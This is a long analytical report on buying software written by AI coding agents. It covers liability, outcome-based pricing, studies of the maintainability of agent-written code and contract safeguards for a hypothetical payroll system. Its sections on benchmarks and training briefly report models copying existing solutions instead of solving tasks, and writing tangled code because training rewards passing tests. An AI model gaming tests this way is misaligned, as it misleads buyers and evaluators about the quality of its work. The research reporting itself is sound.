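A contractor that uses AI can't pass responsibility to the AI system, because the system has no legal personality. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) illustrates this with *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. A tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable. The case concerned false information rather than defective software, but a ministry could expect a similar ruling if its contractor blamed a payroll fault on an AI agent.

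The contractor therefore bears the difference between what it owes the buyer and what it can recover from the AI provider. In the earlier example of a liability cap, a payroll fault cost the ministry 800,000 and the contractor had to pay 500,000. If the contractor had paid an AI provider 24,000 that year, it could normally recover no more than 24,000, and only if the provider had broken a promise. This gives the contractor a good reason to look for faults before delivery, but no new reason to make the code easy to change.

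Contractors may try to exclude liability for AI output in their own contracts. Barnes Law doubts that a general exclusion of "all loss arising from AI output" would protect a supplier as well as the supplier expects, especially if it conflicts with the supplier's main duties. English law also limits some exclusions in business contracts. A ministry still shouldn't rely on defeating the exclusion in a dispute. Striking it out before signing would be simpler, because an ordinary warranty that the payroll system meets its requirements applies whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

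Barnes Law advises suppliers to promise things they can control and verify, such as conformity with an agreed specification, completion of specified tests or an agreed procedure for human review. A promise of human review could be useful to a buyer. The contractor might promise that a named programmer will read all the payroll code that an agent wrote, and keep records of the prompts, the model version and the programmer's corrections. These records would help in a dispute over whether the review took place, though they wouldn't show how carefully the programmer read the code.

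### Lower prices for outsourced work

Clients have started to ask contractors to pass on the benefits of using AI. Some are reopening contracts before renewal to seek price cuts of 25 to 30 percent, Dhruvaraj reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (2026). Others want more work for the same money, faster delivery or a share of the savings. An analyst at the research firm Gartner said such renegotiations were becoming more common but weren't yet widespread. Most involved large companies that could measure the gains from AI.

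Contracts priced by hours, staff or support tickets face the most pressure, because AI reduces those numbers. Dhruvaraj gives the example of a job that used to need five engineers and now needs three. Suppose the five cost a contractor 400,000 a year and the client paid 500,000. Three engineers would cost 240,000, plus perhaps 30,000 for AI tools.

| | Client pays | Contractor spends | Contractor keeps |
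|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| With AI, price cut by 25 percent | 375,000 | 270,000 | 105,000 |
| With AI, price cut by 30 percent | 350,000 | 270,000 | 80,000 |

With the larger price cut, the contractor earns less than it did before it used AI. It could recover the missing 20,000 by having its engineers read less of what the agent writes. A client that negotiates a price cut should therefore also agree on how much review the new price includes.

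There is little public evidence on whether clients ask contractors to disclose AI-written code or give a warranty for it. The requests in Dhruvaraj's article are about money, scope and speed. Barnes Law recommends that contracts for AI-powered services identify any outside models and specify whether a person reviews the output. It adds that naming the model may be worthwhile if a change of provider could affect performance or security. This advice doesn't show how many clients follow it.

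### Paying per resolved question

Some vendors charge for results. Intercom, a customer service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers customers' questions. Since 2023, Intercom has charged 99 cents for each question Fin resolves, and it charges only when the customer confirms that the answer worked, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*.

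Intercom's own definition is looser, because it also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to Fin's help page, 24 hours of silence is enough. Fin has to give an actual answer, so replying to a greeting doesn't count, and Intercom charges at most once per conversation. Intercom's client can therefore owe money because a customer didn't reply, much as a software buyer can accept a system by not replying.

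The price includes some protection against later failure. If the person comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even if the earlier bill covered a different period. But the definition doesn't mention someone who telephones instead or gives up, and Intercom would still charge for a wrong answer that the person believes.

Suppose the ministry used Fin to answer payroll questions and paid $9,900 a month for 10,000 resolutions. If 5 percent of the answers were wrong and each took $20 of a clerk's time to correct (both figures are invented), the mistakes would cost $10,000, slightly more than the whole bill. Even if all 500 people who got wrong answers returned to the same conversations, the ministry would get back only $495, because the refund covers the price of the answer but not the cost of correcting the mistake.

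### A guarantee measured in engineering hours

A completed task is harder to define in software. Cognition charges for Devin's usage, but in June 2026 it offered large customers a guarantee based on what Devin produces. Under the guarantee, described in *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026), an AI agent reviews each completed Devin session, decides whether the result was useful and estimates how long a human engineer would have needed. Cognition converts the hours into money at a standard rate. Near the end of the yearly contract, it compares the total with what the customer consumed and covers any shortfall with credits, up to $10 million.

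*Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (Cognition, 2026) compares the AI's estimates with those of engineers at Cognition's customers. Across 233 sessions, the two had a correlation of 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, and about half of the AI's estimates were within a factor of two of the engineers'. Errors that large partly cancel out over thousands of sessions. The engineers' total was 1.4 times the AI's, so the method may favour the customer. But the engineers were estimating from memory how long work they hadn't done would have taken, and those interviewed knew they were talking to Cognition.

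When Devin proposes a change to a program, Cognition counts the session as useful if the customer merges the change, or adds it to the program. Merging thus serves as acceptance. Cognition acknowledges that its method misses "defects discovered after merging", and that a subtle bug could make a session's true value negative.

Tangled code could even make Devin look more productive. Suppose Devin copies the tax rule into forty places and the ministry merges the code. Next year, Devin makes forty edits for the new tax rate. A human engineer might have needed ten hours for those edits, but only one if the program were well structured, so the estimator could credit Devin with nine extra hours. A contractor paid by the hour for maintenance gains from its own shortcuts in much the same way. There is no sign that Devin writes such code on purpose, but the guarantee gives Cognition no reason to prevent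 it.

The guarantee also pays in credits, so a disappointed customer gets more of Devin's work rather than a refund. Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee* limits eligibility to customers that use Devin at "meaningful scale" and meet the company's other requirements. A customer that qualifies should have the guarantee written into its order form, because Cognition's master agreement overrides promises made outside the contract documents.

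## Whether AI-written code passes its tests and leaves costs behind

Cognition's guarantee counts Devin's work as useful once the customer merges it, even if problems appear later. Nobody seems to have followed AI-written software through years of paid maintenance, so the evidence on its deferred cost is indirect. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine more than whether the code passes its tests, but their findings don't all agree.

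### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. An AI agent gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. Automated tests then check whether the patch works.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared those test results with human judgement in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and four models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

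The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR had already adjusted that figure for strict reviewing. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, so METR scored a model with 34 percent approval at 50 percent. Some of the rejected AI patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

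The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints. The tasks were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines. An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38 percent of them, give or take 19 points. But agents' working code often wasn't usable as it was, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was hard to maintain.

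Newer models did better, and most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. However, GPT-5, released between the two, had much weaker code quality than the Claude models.

A maintainer who rejects a bad patch saves the project the costs it would have caused later. If the ministry accepts a payroll program based only on its tests, nobody screens the code for those costs.

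### Extending code written with AI help

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured how long programmers took to change code written with and without AI tools, whereas reviewers can only predict that code will be hard to change. First, 76 programmers added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, 39 of them with AI tools and 37 without. Then 75 other programmers, randomly assigned code from one group or the other, added a further feature without using AI. Nearly all the participants were professionals, and the researchers counted only solutions that passed the acceptance tests.

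| Result of the second task | Starting from code written with AI | Starting from code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code-quality score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code that tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Programmers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Closer checks of the code's structure gave mixed results: programmers who started from AI-assisted code more often added overlong conditions, while those in the other group more often introduced a different sign of bad design. The AI users had finished the first task in about 31 percent less time, and they seem to have done so without making the next programmer's work noticeably harder.

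The trial was too small to detect modest differences. Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people for the second task. The difference in median time could plausibly be anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes (about 22 percent) slower. In the shortcuts example, changes to sound code would cost about 32,000 a year, so a 22 percent increase would add about 7,000, far less than the 40,000 that the shortcuts add. An added cost as large as the one in the example therefore looks unlikely for this kind of task, but a smaller one is quite possible.

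The application had only about 2,500 lines, so tangled code could do little harm. About half of the participants took breaks, and the researchers had to rely largely on those participants' own estimates of their time. The tools, mainly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, date from late 2024, and nobody handed the entire task to an agent. The result therefore applies best to programmers who use AI and stay in charge of the code.

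### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied real projects over a longer period. It covered 806 open-source projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared how these projects changed with how 1,380 similar projects without the file changed over the same months. This comparison cancels out lasting differences between projects, such as their programming language.

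In the first month the Cursor projects added three to five times as much code as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The harm lasted longer, with automatic warnings about possible faults rising by 30 percent and the code's complexity by 42 percent, though the paper's discussion gives 25 percent for complexity. Duplicated code, the kind of shortcut the ministry found in its tax rule, did not change significantly.

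Larger programs produce more warnings. After adjusting for code growth, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9 percent. Most of the added warnings and complexity therefore came from having more code, but whoever maintains the program still has to deal with all of them.

They also estimate that more complex code slowed later work. But they measured speed in lines added, so a programmer who replaces forty copies of a rule with one would appear slow.

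The projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so a team might have adopted it just as it began a hurried expansion, and matching can't fully correct for that. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. The data end in August 2025 and don't show which models the programmers used. Companies that require code review might catch more of the problems than volunteers do.

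### Agents that build on their own code

A payroll contractor that relies on agents would have them extend their own earlier work year after year. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with 36 problems split into 196 stages. In one problem, an agent first writes a tool that searches Python code, and later stages add other programming languages, more complicated searches and automatic corrections. At each stage the agent has to build on its own earlier code, without seeing the tests or the later requirements.

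The researchers measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. They first give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines has a mass of 160. Ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each have a combined mass of 160, so a program made of all eleven has an erosion of 50 percent. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

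None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, but it passed every test at only 14.8 percent of the stages. This standard is harsh because the tests accumulate, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Counting only the new tests at each stage, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1 percent.

Erosion increased in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages and repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options. The table averages the runs across all stages and uses the latest version of each human project.

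| Code written by | Model released | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 2025 | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 2026 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT 5.5 | 2026 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
| People, in 473 open-source projects | | | 34% | 19% |

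OpenAI's newer models wrote clearly tidier code than its older one, while code from Anthropic's models became slightly less tidy. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these levels of tidiness are out of date.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because no human programmers attempted the same problems. The researchers also chose some of the 137 patterns because agents were known to produce them, which makes agents more likely to score badly. They report that agents' code deteriorates several times faster than people's, but they compare stages that each add a whole feature with recorded changes to human projects, which may only correct a typing error. The steady decline within the agents' own programs is better evidence.

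The average price of an agent's work on a stage rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last. The increase may come from technical debt, from the larger amount of code to read at the start of later stages, or from those stages being harder. The study doesn't separate these causes.

### When the tests are wrong

METR's maintainers found bad patches that had passed the tests. Tests can also reject good patches, and the benchmarks that companies use to compare coding models turned out to contain many tests that did this.

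OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it was giving up the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models didn't reliably solve. According to the blog Useful Machines, 59.4 percent of them had serious problems in their tests or descriptions, and some tests rejected solutions that worked. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16 percent of the full set. The research organisation Epoch AI had put the share of flawed tasks at 5 to 10 percent. METR's maintainers reviewed some failed patches and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 tasks.

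OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. Some tests required the exact names that the original programmers had used inside their code, but the task descriptions didn't give those names.

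The same benchmark could also overstate a model's ability. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it after finding that some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. When a model does this, its score depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts the copied answers.

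Test writers can avoid some of these faults. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has one person write the tests and another write a reference solution, each using the same specification but working separately. Each new test must fail on the previous version of the program and pass on the new version and all later ones. A buyer would learn nothing about a feature from a test that passes before the feature is added.

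### Why a model takes shortcuts

The contractor in the shortcuts example copies the tax rule because it saves 60,000 in labour, but a coding model doesn't keep any savings. He et al. suggest that models may write overcomplicated code because their training rewards passing tests more than readability. Their data can't confirm this, but if it is true, Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured work would arise in the model's training rather than in the contract.

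If models write untidy code partly because of their training, instructions should be able to change that. Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a list of wasteful coding habits to avoid, and GPT 5.5 wrote much tidier code than it did by default. Its erosion fell from 49 to 21 percent, below the average for the human projects, and its verbosity fell from 32 to 21 percent, close to the human average. But the models' code still usually deteriorated from stage to stage, except GPT 5.4's.

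GPT 5.5's tidier code also passed every test at fewer stages, 9.2 percent compared with 14.8 percent before, while GPT 5.3 Codex's share stayed the same. Across the models and the two kinds of instructions tested, each stage cost about 12 percent more.

A human contractor can take more care if tangled code will cost it money. A contract penalty doesn't change a trained model, but it can influence the people who choose the model, write its instructions and decide how much of its code to read. Those people may have the same motive to leave code tangled that contractors had before. If the ministry pays only for passing tests, a firm that asks its agents for tidy code may spend more on each stage and pass fewer stages.

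## Which safeguards carry over to AI-delivered work

Safeguards in outsourced software contracts either make someone pay for a bad delivery or help the buyer notice one in time. Whether a safeguard still works when an AI agent writes the code depends on four conditions, though most safeguards need only one or two of them. Someone liable must still exist when the cost appears, the buyer must be able to prove a fault, the cost must fall on whoever chose the shortcut, and the buyer must be able to inspect the work.

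### Four conditions in three kinds of purchase

When the ministry's own staff run a coding agent, nobody outside the ministry is liable for the payroll program beyond the limited promises in the provider's terms. The ministry bears the later cost of any shortcut it takes, though the person who chose the shortcut may not. A project manager who must launch by April may accept tangled code that another department then has to pay to maintain for the next five years. The ministry also has to inspect the code itself, even though it may have bought the agent because it had too few programmers.

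A contractor that uses an agent is liable for the finished program, and the ministry can prove a fault in the usual way, for instance by showing that the payroll program miscalculates someone's pay. That is much easier than proving a claim against the AI provider.

AI might make contractors more likely to go out of business, though. If two programmers with agents can build a payroll system that used to take ten people, smaller firms will bid for the work. In the shortcuts example, a contractor that promised five years of repairs and changes for a fixed fee faces 200,000 of extra work, and a firm with 50,000 in the bank might close rather than do it. It is too early to know how common such firms will be, but a bank guarantee protects the ministry up to the guaranteed amount.

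A vendor that sells completed tasks usually defines "completed" itself and risks little more than the price of the task. If it takes a shortcut, the ministry bears the cost. The vendor may even earn more from the shortcut if updating the tax rate next year takes forty edits and it charges for each one. The ministry can inspect any single task, but with thousands of small ones it will probably check only a few.

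### The safeguards compared

The entries in the table are inferences from how each safeguard works with human contractors.

| Safeguard | What it needs most | Ministry runs the agent | Contractor uses an agent | Vendor sells completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests | Ability to inspect | Useful as a check on its own staff | Useful | Useful if the ministry's tests define completion |
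| Warranty | Liable party, provable fault | Not available | Useful for faults | Only if negotiated |
| Fixed fee for repairs and changes | Liable party, cost on whoever chose the shortcut | Not needed | Useful if the firm can bear a loss | Useful if the fee covers results |
| One contract to build and operate | Liable party, cost on whoever chose the shortcut | The ministry already does both | Useful, with the old limits | Only if the vendor also runs the system |
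| Source-code escrow | Ability to inspect the deposit | Not needed | Useful if the contractor keeps the code | Rarely needed |
| Handover notes and help | Ability to inspect | Notes needed | Useful | Notes needed |
| Trial work | Ability to inspect | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Code-quality rating | Ability to inspect | Useful as a warning | Useful, but may miss a lot | Only if the vendor accepts a target |
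| Lifetime-cost comparison | Liable party behind the forecast | Must include the ministry's own checking | Useful with binding quotes | Must include repeat tasks |

Acceptance tests carry over easily, and coding agents give buyers a new reason to rerun old tests. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each run with two models, attempted the later changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own. They solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, success fell from 33.6 to 19.6 percent.

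In two thirds of cases, the agents' own code was already failing an earlier test when the new task began. The agents hadn't been asked to fix these failures and couldn't see the tests, and they rarely repaired them. A buyer would keep many of these failures out by rerunning every earlier test after each change and rejecting the change if any test fails.

Warranties, fixed fees and bundled contracts all need a liable party that will still be there later, so they work much better when a ministry hires a contractor that uses AI than when it runs the agent itself. A fixed fee that includes changes is still the most useful of these in the shortcuts example, because the contractor pays for tangled code whether a person or an AI wrote it. A ministry buying from a vendor that sells work by the task should set a price for a result, such as "next year's tax rates work by 1 January", so that the vendor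 earns the same whether it makes one edit or forty.

Hourly pay means less when an agent does most of the work. But a contractor that bills its AI use at cost plus 20 percent earns more from code that takes an agent longer to read, just as it used to earn more from code that took a programmer longer.

Escrow matters less when the ministry already holds the code. The ministry still needs notes on the code, which agents can write easily. But notes that an agent writes from the finished program would describe the program's mistakes too, as ICL's design documents for Horizon did. The handover should therefore also include the original pay rules, the tests, and the instructions the contractor gave its agents.

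Ratings could miss some of what makes AI-written code hard to extend. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started from 1,377 programming tasks. They deleted the working parts of some functions and asked an agent to rewrite them, keeping the agent's version only if it passed the same tests as the human one. An agent then tried to make a further change to both the human-written and agent-written versions.

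The agents usually did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Common complexity measures mostly failed to explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better. A payroll program could therefore score well on complexity and still be harder for the next agent to work on, because it accepts a negative number of hours without reporting an error.

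To compare lifetime costs, the ministry needs a firm that will commit to its forecast. Borg points out that a firm bidding to maintain another firm's program has to guess how much technical debt the program contains, and suggests that analysing the code would improve the bid. The ministry could let several firms examine the payroll code before final acceptance and ask each for a binding maintenance price. High quotes from all of them would suggest that the code is hard to maintain.

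### How liability could reach the model

A contractor facing a penalty can change the instructions it gives the model, or switch to a different model, without anyone retraining one. The penalty could also affect the model's provider, though the ways this might happen are inferred from the contracts and have not been observed.

Contractors can put pressure on the provider by leaving. A typical provider caps its liability at a year's fees, so losing a contractor for a year reduces its revenue by as much as it would pay on the largest possible claim. The contractor doesn't have to prove anything to leave. If enough customers leave because the code is expensive to change, the provider has a commercial reason to train its next model differently.

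That signal may arrive very late. The ministry might discover the tangled code in year three, after the provider has replaced the model several times. The contractor also has to know that the agent caused the problem, rather than its own hurried instructions. Tests at delivery that measure how hard the code is to change would get this information to the provider much sooner.

A contract can also mention training directly. The Mondaq article on AI agents notes that many contracts require suppliers to follow "good industry practice", which it suggests might include logging incidents and retraining or updating the model. But the standard depends on what other capable suppliers do, so a provider whose model copies tax rules may still be following good practice if every other provider's model does the same.

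A vendor that trains its own model and sells completed tasks would have the most direct way to reduce later costs, if its pay depended on them. It could record which of its changes later caused expensive work and train the model to avoid similar changes. But it would also train the model for whatever the contract measured. If the bonus depended on changes in the first 90 days, the model might learn to write code that is easy to change during that period but not necessarily afterwards.

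### Terms that nobody writes down

Even a provider that wants its model to write maintainable code has to specify what counts as maintainable. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield discussed a more general form of this problem in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

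Economists have long studied the same difficulty between employers and workers. Ideally, they would sign a complete contingent contract, which says what the worker must do in every possible situation. Real contracts always leave gaps, because nobody can foresee every situation or describe it well enough for a court. The objective a designer gives an AI system has gaps too, and *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) compares an incomplete contract with a reward that leaves out something people value.

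Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is that courts, custom and shared ideas of decent behaviour fill the gaps in human contracts. If the payroll specification doesn't say where to keep bank details, a contractor still knows not to put them on a public website. An AI system's stated objective has no such support unless somebody builds it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research into AI that could fill gaps in its objective as people fill gaps in a contract, by drawing on the surrounding law and culture.

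Today's coding agents have probably learned many customs from the human writing and code they trained on. An agent that builds a payroll system, for example, will normally protect bank details without being told. But agents may learn some customs less well than others. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some working patches for ignoring their projects' conventions, which a good programmer would have picked up from the surrounding code.

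Researchers can test this by leaving the custom out of the request. In one task from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), an agent gets an ordinary request, with no mention of maintainability, to let users type a filter such as "status=open, priority=3". Hidden checks then look for shortcuts, such as code that handles the same field in two places. Some tasks involve a single change, while others have several steps because the harm appears only as the program grows. The researchers design each check for one program and warn that the individual text searches aren't general measures of maintainability.

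Contracts with human developers also protect the ministry a little less in this case than the argument implies. Courts would probably give the ministry little help over the copied tax rule even if a person had written it. The ministry has to write the requirement down whether a firm or an agent does the work.

The law still applies to the company that uses the agent. If a court decides that a payroll system must be reasonably easy to update, the contractor has to turn that into instructions and checks, which will have gaps of their own. An agent told never to duplicate code might write one enormous function that handles every case, and someone would have to notice that the code is no better.

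### Cheaper review and more trial work

AI can help buyers notice problems in the code. In the earlier example, a programmer needed 250 hours to read the payroll code, which cost 20,000. Suppose a reviewing agent costs 500 and a programmer spends 25 hours checking its findings, which costs another 2,000. Each review would then cost 2,500, and the ministry could afford one at every stage of the project instead of only one at the end.

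The ministry itself should hire the reviewer and choose a different model from the one that wrote the code, since a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. It could test the reviewer by adding twenty known shortcuts to a copy of the program. If the reviewer finds only eight of them, a clean report on the original program is weak evidence that it has no shortcuts.

Trial work also becomes affordable for smaller purchases. In the earlier example, a trial of three human contractors cost the ministry 30,000 and paid for itself if it cut the chance of 200,000 in deferred costs by 15 percentage points. If agents reduced the cost of the trial to 3,000, a cut of 1.5 points would be enough.

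Buyers should use the low price to run more trials, because a single result is weak evidence. In one of Patel and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 6.2 points better on agent-written code than on human code, contrary to the general pattern. The comparison covered 16 tasks, so the difference was one task.

An agent doesn't get tired or careless after the contract is won, as a human team might. But the contractor can switch to a cheaper model or spend less time on review, and the model's provider can update it. The contract should record the model and instructions used in the trial, and let the ministry repeat the trial after any change.

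### Surprise changes as an acceptance test

The ministry could also extend the timed change that checks the handover notes to test the whole program. Before signing, it would have a different agent or an outside programmer make several surprise changes, and it would record what they cost. Parts of this idea are quite old. TMAP's *Maintainability testing*, a guide for software testers, describes timing specific maintenance tasks as the main way to measure maintainability in action. The software architecture site arc42 lists the effort needed for representative changes as a typical acceptance criterion.

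The closest precedent for the surprise is in American military hardware testing. Under the Department of Defense's *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (1973), a test team chose a fault and put it into the equipment while the technician was out of sight. The team also hid any spare parts or manuals that would give the fault away. The technician had the same training and skill as the people who would maintain the equipment in service, and the team recorded how long each part of the repair took. The department later cancelled the standard in favour of a handbook, according to Document Center's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-471*.

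*Maintainability Demonstration Plans*, part of the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, shows how to use repair times to decide whether a system passes. In one example, an average repair time of 30 minutes is good and 60 minutes is bad. The test has a 10 percent chance of failing the good system and a 10 percent chance of passing the bad one. According to the manual, passing a bad system is the worse mistake in most engineering, because the buyer then pays higher support costs for years.

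The ministry can use the same reasoning to decide how many changes to try. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common assumption for repairs, the number needed is roughly:

n = ((1.28 + 1.28) · σ / ln k)²

Here *k* is how many times longer a change takes in bad code than in good code, and σ is the spread of the logarithms of the times. Each 1.28 represents a 10 percent risk of error. The table assumes σ is 1, so about two thirds of changes take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the typical one.

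| How long changes take in the bad code | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| 2.25 times as long, as in the shortcuts example | 10 |
| Twice as long | 14 |
| 22 percent longer | 167 |

Ten one-day changes by a programmer at 80 an hour would cost 6,400, a reasonable price for detecting code as bad as in the example. Detecting the 22 percent slowdown that Borg, Hewett and colleagues couldn't rule out would cost more than 100,000 with programmers, but perhaps only a few thousand with agents.

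If payment depends on the test result and the risk of each kind of mistake is 10 percent, the ministry would have to withhold more than 75,000 after a failed test to make the 60,000 saving unattractive. A careful contractor would then expect to lose about 7,500 from the chance of wrongly failing the test, and would probably add that to its price.

The contractor shouldn't be able to guess the changes. One of the manual's methods is to start with four times as many tasks as the test needs and choose among them at random, in proportion to how often each kind occurs. The ministry could write forty possible changes, seal the list before signing the contract and draw ten after delivery. Going by the old figures from the University at Albany, about five of the ten would be enhancements, three would adapt the payroll to new circumstances and two would correct faults. The ministry should also keep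 the name of the testing agent secret, because otherwise the contractor could tune its code and notes to that agent.

The ministry also has to know how long each change should take in good code. Pan et al. and Patel et al. could compare against human developers' code, but a ministry normally has only one payroll program. It could agree with the contractor on a target time for each kind of change, or have another agent build a second version of one part and try the same changes on both. Neither standard is perfect. The second version, for example, might be just as tangled.

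The two studies also bear on what to record. Pan and colleagues found that when agents succeeded on both their own code and the developers' code, they typically used only about 3 percent more tokens, the units in which providers bill for text, on their own. The difference was mainly in how often they failed. A test that recorded only the bill for successful changes could therefore pass a very poor program. The ministry should count failed changes and rerun all the old tests after each change.

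The studies disagree about whether code that passes its tests can still hinder the next agent. Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage once an agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests, whereas Patel and colleagues found one even though both versions had passed the same tests. The changes in Pan's study were small, with a typical human solution of 17 lines, and the two studies used different models. If Pan's result holds more widely, thorough tests would catch most of what hinders the next agent, but if Patel's does, the ministry also needs the surprise changes.

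An agent's success may also be a poor guide to how well a person would do. Patel and colleagues left out human programmers because recruiting enough of them was beyond the study's scope. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on assessing research software, warns that AI-written code can score well on structural measures and still be hard for people to understand. It suggests that the time taken to make a change and the effort of reviewing it may better reflect maintenance costs. If people will maintain the payroll software, they should make at least some of the ten changes.

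None of these sources describes a software contract in which payment depends on surprise changes made by an agent, so a buyer who tried one would be experimenting. It would be sensible to start with a small purchase.

### If rewriting becomes cheap

All this effort may be unnecessary if agents make tangled code cheap to replace. In an invented case, the ministry spends 20,000 on repairs in the first year, then 2,000 for an agent to rewrite the payroll code and 28,000 for its own staff to check the new version. If the new code is sound, the shortcuts have cost the ministry 50,000, a quarter of the original 200,000.

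| | Contractor saves | Buyer's later cost | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60,000 | 200,000 | Lose 140,000 |
| Later cost falls to a quarter | 60,000 | 50,000 | Gain 10,000 |
| Both fall to a quarter | 15,000 | 50,000 | Lose 35,000 |

In the second row, the shortcut gives the buyer and contractor a combined gain. This happens whenever the later cost falls below 30 percent of its old level and the saving stays at 60,000. But the ministry itself benefits only if it knows about the shortcut and gets a discount of more than 50,000.

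But the saving will probably not stay at 60,000. If an agent can clean up the payroll software cheaply after a year, the contractor can use the same agent before delivery. The saving from the shortcut and the cost of later repairs then both fall, and if they fall by the same proportion, the shortcut is still a bad deal. It becomes worthwhile only if AI cuts the cost of later repairs much faster than the cost of careful work.

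Some evidence suggests that it could. Pan and colleagues found that when the earlier tests passed, agents worked on their own code about as successfully as on people's, at only slightly higher cost. A ministry might also reasonably wait for better agents before reducing its technical debt, since the same rewrite could cost less in two years. But the study followed only three changes at a time, so it can't show what happens to a payroll system after five years of quick patches.

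Other findings suggest that maintenance costs remain. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people make almost nine in ten of the later recorded changes to agent-written code, and advises teams to budget for its maintenance as they would for human-written code. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives early evidence that models may use more tokens to write tests for poorly structured code. That would raise maintenance costs even if agents did all the work, though newer models might handle such code better.

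Checking a new payroll program also costs much more than writing it. In the invented case, the agent's work accounts for 2,000 of the rewrite's total cost of 30,000. Somebody has to confirm that night staff still get the right allowance and that people with two jobs get paid for both, perhaps by running the old and new programs side by side for several months. A ministry that expects to replace its code cheaply should therefore spend more of its money on tests and a written record of its pay rules, because every later rewrite will need them.
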